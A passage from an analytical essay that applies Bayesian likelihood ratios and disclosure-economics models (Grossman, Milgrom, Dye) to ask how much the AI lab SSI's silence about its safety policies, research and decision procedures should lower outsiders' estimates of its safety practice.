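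Odds of 2 to 3 are a probability of 40%, so the missing policy lowers the estimate by ten percentage points.

Now take a lab with products and a legal duty to publish. A careful lab in that position would almost never lack a policy, so the probabilities might be 0.05 if practice is good and 0.4 if it is poor:

1 × (0.05 ÷ 0.4) = 1/8

The estimate falls to about 11%. The same document is missing in both cases, but the lab with a duty to publish it has few innocent reasons for not doing so. SSI is more like the secretive lab, because American publication duties exempt companies without revenue.

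With the same figures, a secretive lab would have a policy with probability 0.4 if its practice is good and 0.1 if it is poor, so finding one would raise the estimated chance that its practice is good from 50% to 80%. At the lab with a duty to publish, a policy would raise it only to 61%, because most careless labs would have one too. On these assumptions, SSI has more to gain from publishing than it loses by staying silent. The gain would shrink if careless labs noticed it and began writing policies too.

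Someone who starts at 80% because of Sutskever's past would drop to 73% after finding no policy at SSI, and someone who starts at 20% would drop to 14%. They would still disagree almost as much as before.

### Three silences with one cause

It is tempting to count the missing policy, the missing research and the missing job advertisements as three separate pieces of evidence. If each had the same likelihood ratio, the outsider would calculate:

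1 × 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 8/27

That is a probability of about 23%, which looks much worse for the lab than 40%. But multiplying the ratios is correct only if the silences are independent, meaning that among labs with equally good practice, those without a policy are no more likely to lack published research than those with one.

If a founder decides at the start to publish nothing, that one decision produces all three silences. If careful labs make that decision with probability 0.6 and careless ones with probability 0.9, the three silences together have the same likelihood ratio as one, and the estimate should stay at 40%. A real lab probably falls somewhere between these cases. Once an outsider knows that a lab has no policy, the probability that it also has no papers might be 0.95 for a careful lab and 0.98 for a careless one. Two further silences like this would lower the estimate only from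 40% to about 39%.

If a lab is as quiet about other subjects as it is about safety, the silences may have a common cause. SSI has published no capability research either, and it didn't announce its second funding round.

If careful and careless labs were equally likely to choose general secrecy, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the estimate would stay at 50%, no matter how many silences the outsider counted. The disagreement about SSI is therefore mostly about why a lab would choose secrecy.

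### The argument that silence reveals bad news

In the early 1980s, economists argued that buyers should assume the worst about a company that discloses nothing. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the reasoning with boxes of apples. A box can hold up to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many are inside. He may say as little as he likes, but he can't lie. If he says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said that there were at least three.

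Smith illustrates the reasoning in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* with students whose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their grades, the silent students average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 seems worse than they are and would gain by revealing theirs. Once they do, the average among the silent falls to 2.45, and students between 2.45 and 2.9 have the same reason to reveal their grades. Economists call this process unravelling, and it continues until only the worst student has nothing to gain.

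Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman who chooses which facts about a product to report. The buyer's best attitude is "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response is to reveal everything. Buyers can reason this way without any experience of the seller. Grossman considered a monopolist with a new product and no repeat customers, so the argument seems well suited to a young lab unlike any other.

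For a lab's silence to show that its practice is poor, all of these premises have to hold:

1. The lab knows how good its practice is, and outsiders know that it knows.
2. It can prove what it knows, and it can't get away with lying.
3. Disclosure costs it practically nothing.
4. It gains when its audience thinks better of its safety practice.
5. The audience notices the silence and assumes the worst.

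If disclosure is a burden, silence still indicates lower quality, but less strongly. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and disclosure lowers every lab's payoff by 0.1 on the same scale. If labs below some cutoff T stay silent, their average quality is T ÷ 2, and outsiders judge each of them by that average. A lab at the cutoff does equally well by disclosing or staying silent, so T − 0.1 = T ÷ 2, which gives T = 0.2. If the burden is 0.3, the cutoff rises to 0.6. More labs then stay silent, but every silent lab is still worse than every lab that discloses.

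That ranking fails when the cost of disclosure differs between companies and outsiders don't know it. An excellent company with a valuable secret may then stay silent while a mediocre one with no secrets publishes. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) fits a model of this kind to companies' forecasts of their own earnings, and estimates that this cost is high on average and varies widely. Many of the forecasts contained bad news, which the older models rule out. SSI could easily have a high disclosure cost, at least for its alignment method.

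Unravelling is often incomplete in ordinary markets too. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) notes that makers of healthier foods tend to use voluntary nutrition labels, while makers of less healthy foods often don't. It adds that AI companies can choose what to include in the cards they publish about their models. A lab can therefore leave one bad result out of a long and informative report.

### Companies with nothing to show

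In Milgrom's model, the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. Milgrom suggested studying a salesman when nobody can verify what he knows, but left that problem to others. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) took up a version of it, asking why managers withhold information whose release wouldn't harm the business. Dye answered that some managers have no information and can't prove it, so a manager with bad news can pass for one of them.

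Suppose again that quality runs evenly from 0 to 1, and that half of all firms have no evidence of their quality. These firms have to stay silent, and their average quality is 0.5. Suppose that firms with evidence hide it whenever it shows a quality below 0.5. Two thirds of the silent firms then have nothing to show, and the rest are hiding qualities that average 0.25. Together the silent firms average about 0.42, so a firm that can prove a quality of 0.45 would do better to disclose it. The cutoff has to fall until a firm exactly at it does equally well either way:

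T = (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5T × T/2) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5T)

The numerator adds up the quality of firms that have no evidence and firms that hide it, and the denominator is the share of all firms that stay silent. The equation simplifies to T² + 2T − 1 = 0, so T is √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

Silence now covers a mixture of firms. About 71% of the silent ones have nothing to show, and 29% are hiding something. More than a third of them are better than the average firm. An outsider who meets a silent firm should lower the expected quality from 0.5 to 0.41, which is far from the zero that Grossman's buyers would assume. The answer depends heavily on how many firms lack evidence:

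| Share of firms with no evidence | Average quality of silent firms | Share of silent firms hiding something |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.49 | 5% |

Smith points out that the same reasoning applies to managers who don't care what the market thinks, and to managers who know the truth but can't convey it credibly. The AI labs with "no evidence" would therefore include one that has tested its model carefully but can't convince anyone of the results.

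But Dye's reply is a weaker defense of a lab's silence than of an ordinary company's. In his model, whether a manager has information is a matter of luck, unrelated to how good the firm is. A lab that has no test results because it never ran the tests, however, has poor safety practices for that reason. A lack of results is more excusable for alignment, which even the best researchers can't yet test conclusively.

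A lab may also withhold encouraging safety results. *Estimating Disclosure Models* (Marinovic, 2020) describes firms that decide each year whether to disclose. A firm that discloses something one year shows that it has information, which makes its silence the next year more suspicious. If SSI published encouraging test results for one model, people would ask about the next, so a cautious lawyer might advise against publishing any.

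### Which premises hold for SSI

The premises hold best for decision procedures. SSI must know whether anybody can stop a training run against the chief executive's wishes, and it could say so with little effort or risk. Its silence here is therefore a worse sign than its silence about security, where details could help a thief, or about alignment, where SSI may not know how well it has done.

Even if SSI named a person with the power to stop a run, outsiders would have no way to check that the power was real. They also can't check SSI's statement that its safety always remains "ahead". Grossman describes a similar problem, in which a doctor may be the best in existence but can't prove it to a patient at reasonable cost.

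Grossman suggests that a seller who can't prove quality can offer a warranty instead. This works for cars because the buyer can see that the car has broken down and the manufacturer can afford to fix it. A lab can't usefully insure the public against a catastrophe that would cost far more than the lab is worth. It could instead promise to pay a large sum if an auditor found that it had broken its own stopping rule, but it would have to give the auditor access.

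It is also unclear whom SSI needs to satisfy. It has no customers, so it depends mainly on its investors. They have some reason to want proof of safety, because the only product SSI plans to sell is a safe superintelligence and a serious accident could wipe out their stake. But an investor can't lose more than it put in, even if the accident harms millions of people who never invested. Investors also benefit from speed, so they will probably want less caution than the public would.

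SSI's valuation rose more than sixfold in about seven months without any public evidence of its safety practice. Its backers may have seen such evidence privately or invested for other reasons. IT之家's *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026), an account of the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporting, attributes the valuation to Sutskever's reputation in the field, which suggests investors were mainly betting on him.

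Labs can also disclose their work privately, as when Nvidia looked at SSI's research. Even if unravelling worked perfectly among investors, and SSI had shown them every safety test it ran, the public would see no more than it does now.

The premise that the audience assumes the worst is doubtful for both investors and the public. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple game in which one player could reveal information to another or withhold it. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news, as the theory predicts. But many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on what it had hidden. The public gets almost no such feedback about AI labs. If silence does SSI little harm, SSI has little reason to end it, whatever its safety practices are like.

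Too few of the premises hold to conclude that SSI's practice is poor. But they hold well enough, especially for decision procedures, to make its silence weak evidence of poor practice. The illustrative drop from 50% to 40% seems about right.

### Why carelessness is easier to detect than care

One fact can be enough to show that a lab is careless, but a lab is careful only if many things are true at once. An outsider who confirms one good practice therefore still doesn't know whether the others are in place, just as a clean scan of a company's network doesn't rule out weaknesses that the scan didn't check for.

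Bad practice is also more likely to harm people, anger employees and attract reporters. Suppose the chance that a serious failure becomes public within a few years is 20% if a lab's practice is poor and 2% if it is good. If an outsider starts with a 50% estimate that the practice is good, such a failure lowers the estimate to 9%, but its absence raises it only to 55%. Milgrom gives a similar example, in which a period without failure is good news about a system whose failure rate is unknown. Silence is stronger evidence of good practice when a failure would have been more likely to become public.

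A safety failure is less likely to become public at a small lab with no product. If the chance of a public failure is 0.05 with weak safety practices and 0.005 with strong ones, a clean record raises the probability that the lab's practices are strong from 50% to only 51%. SSI's record of no public failures in more than two years is therefore very weak evidence that its practices are strong.

Outsiders would usually miss bad practice at a lab like SSI, even if the assumed probabilities favour detection. The asymmetry is in what they can conclude once they have found something.

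### Three views of a lab that keeps quiet

Some people think secrecy should count against a lab, a view that the Grossman and Milgrom argument supports and the AI Safety Index in effect applies. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave a D- or an F for safety frameworks to all four companies that hadn't published one, although the institute concedes that poor transparency is hard to tell from poor practice. Penalizing silence gives labs a reason to disclose, but it can be unfair to a careful lab with real secrets, and it rewards companies that write well about safety.

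Careless labs are probably more likely than careful ones to publish nothing about any of their work, because they have the same commercial reasons for secrecy and also something embarrassing to hide. If so, a lab's silence about safety is some evidence of carelessness, even when the lab is silent about everything else. Others regard such general secrecy as neutral, which would be right if careful and careless labs were equally likely to choose it. For that to be true, careful labs would need other, stronger reasons for secrecy. Some may have them, for example because they understand better how dangerous their research would be in the wrong hands.

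A third group thinks the burden of proof should rise with the danger. On this view, when a company wants to build something capable of killing large numbers of people, the company, not outsiders, should have the burden of showing whether it can do so safely. The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025 takes this position, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (SSI's one goal) until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues more moderately that the systemic risks of frontier AI call for wider duties of care and thorough documentation of how companies manage risk.

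People who hold these views can seem to disagree about the same thing when they don't. Whether secrecy counts against a lab is a question about belief, and likelihood ratios can answer it. The burden of proof concerns a decision, namely how sure somebody must be before trusting the lab. If trusting a careful lab brings a benefit B and trusting a careless one causes a harm H, it makes sense to trust the lab only if the probability that it is careful is greater than:

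H ÷ (H + B)

If the harm and the benefit are equal, the outsider needs to be more than 50% sure that the lab's practice is good. If the harm is nine times as large, the threshold is 90%, and if it is 99 times as large, 99%. An engineer who thinks there is a 40% chance that SSI's practice is good might sensibly take a job there, since the worst likely result for their career is a wasted year. A government with the same estimate could sensibly refuse to let SSI train a superintelligence without inspection.

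Keeping the two apart lets a cautious regulator say that 40% is too low for the decision at hand. The regulator can then avoid the common mistake of declaring that a silent lab is probably reckless, which the evidence doesn't support.

Secrecy also matters less when the burden of proof is high. If the required figure is 99%, a secretive lab at 40% fails, but so does an open lab that has published a good framework and raised its estimate to 80%. Critics can fairly object that the rule would amount to a ban, since no lab could pass while auditors lack the tools to rule out a hidden training run. Supporters of the Statement would presumably accept that, since they ask for a prohibition. Someone who wants the work to continue under supervision needs a lower figure or a way to raise the estimates.

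A government could update its estimate of how likely SSI is to be careful by asking in confidence who can stop a training run, and for the records that show it. Competitors would learn nothing from the answer, so secrecy would be a poor excuse for refusing. A careful lab might refuse with probability 0.1 and a careless one with probability 0.4. If the government initially thought there was a 40% chance that SSI was careful, a refusal would lower that to 14% and an answer would raise it to 50%.
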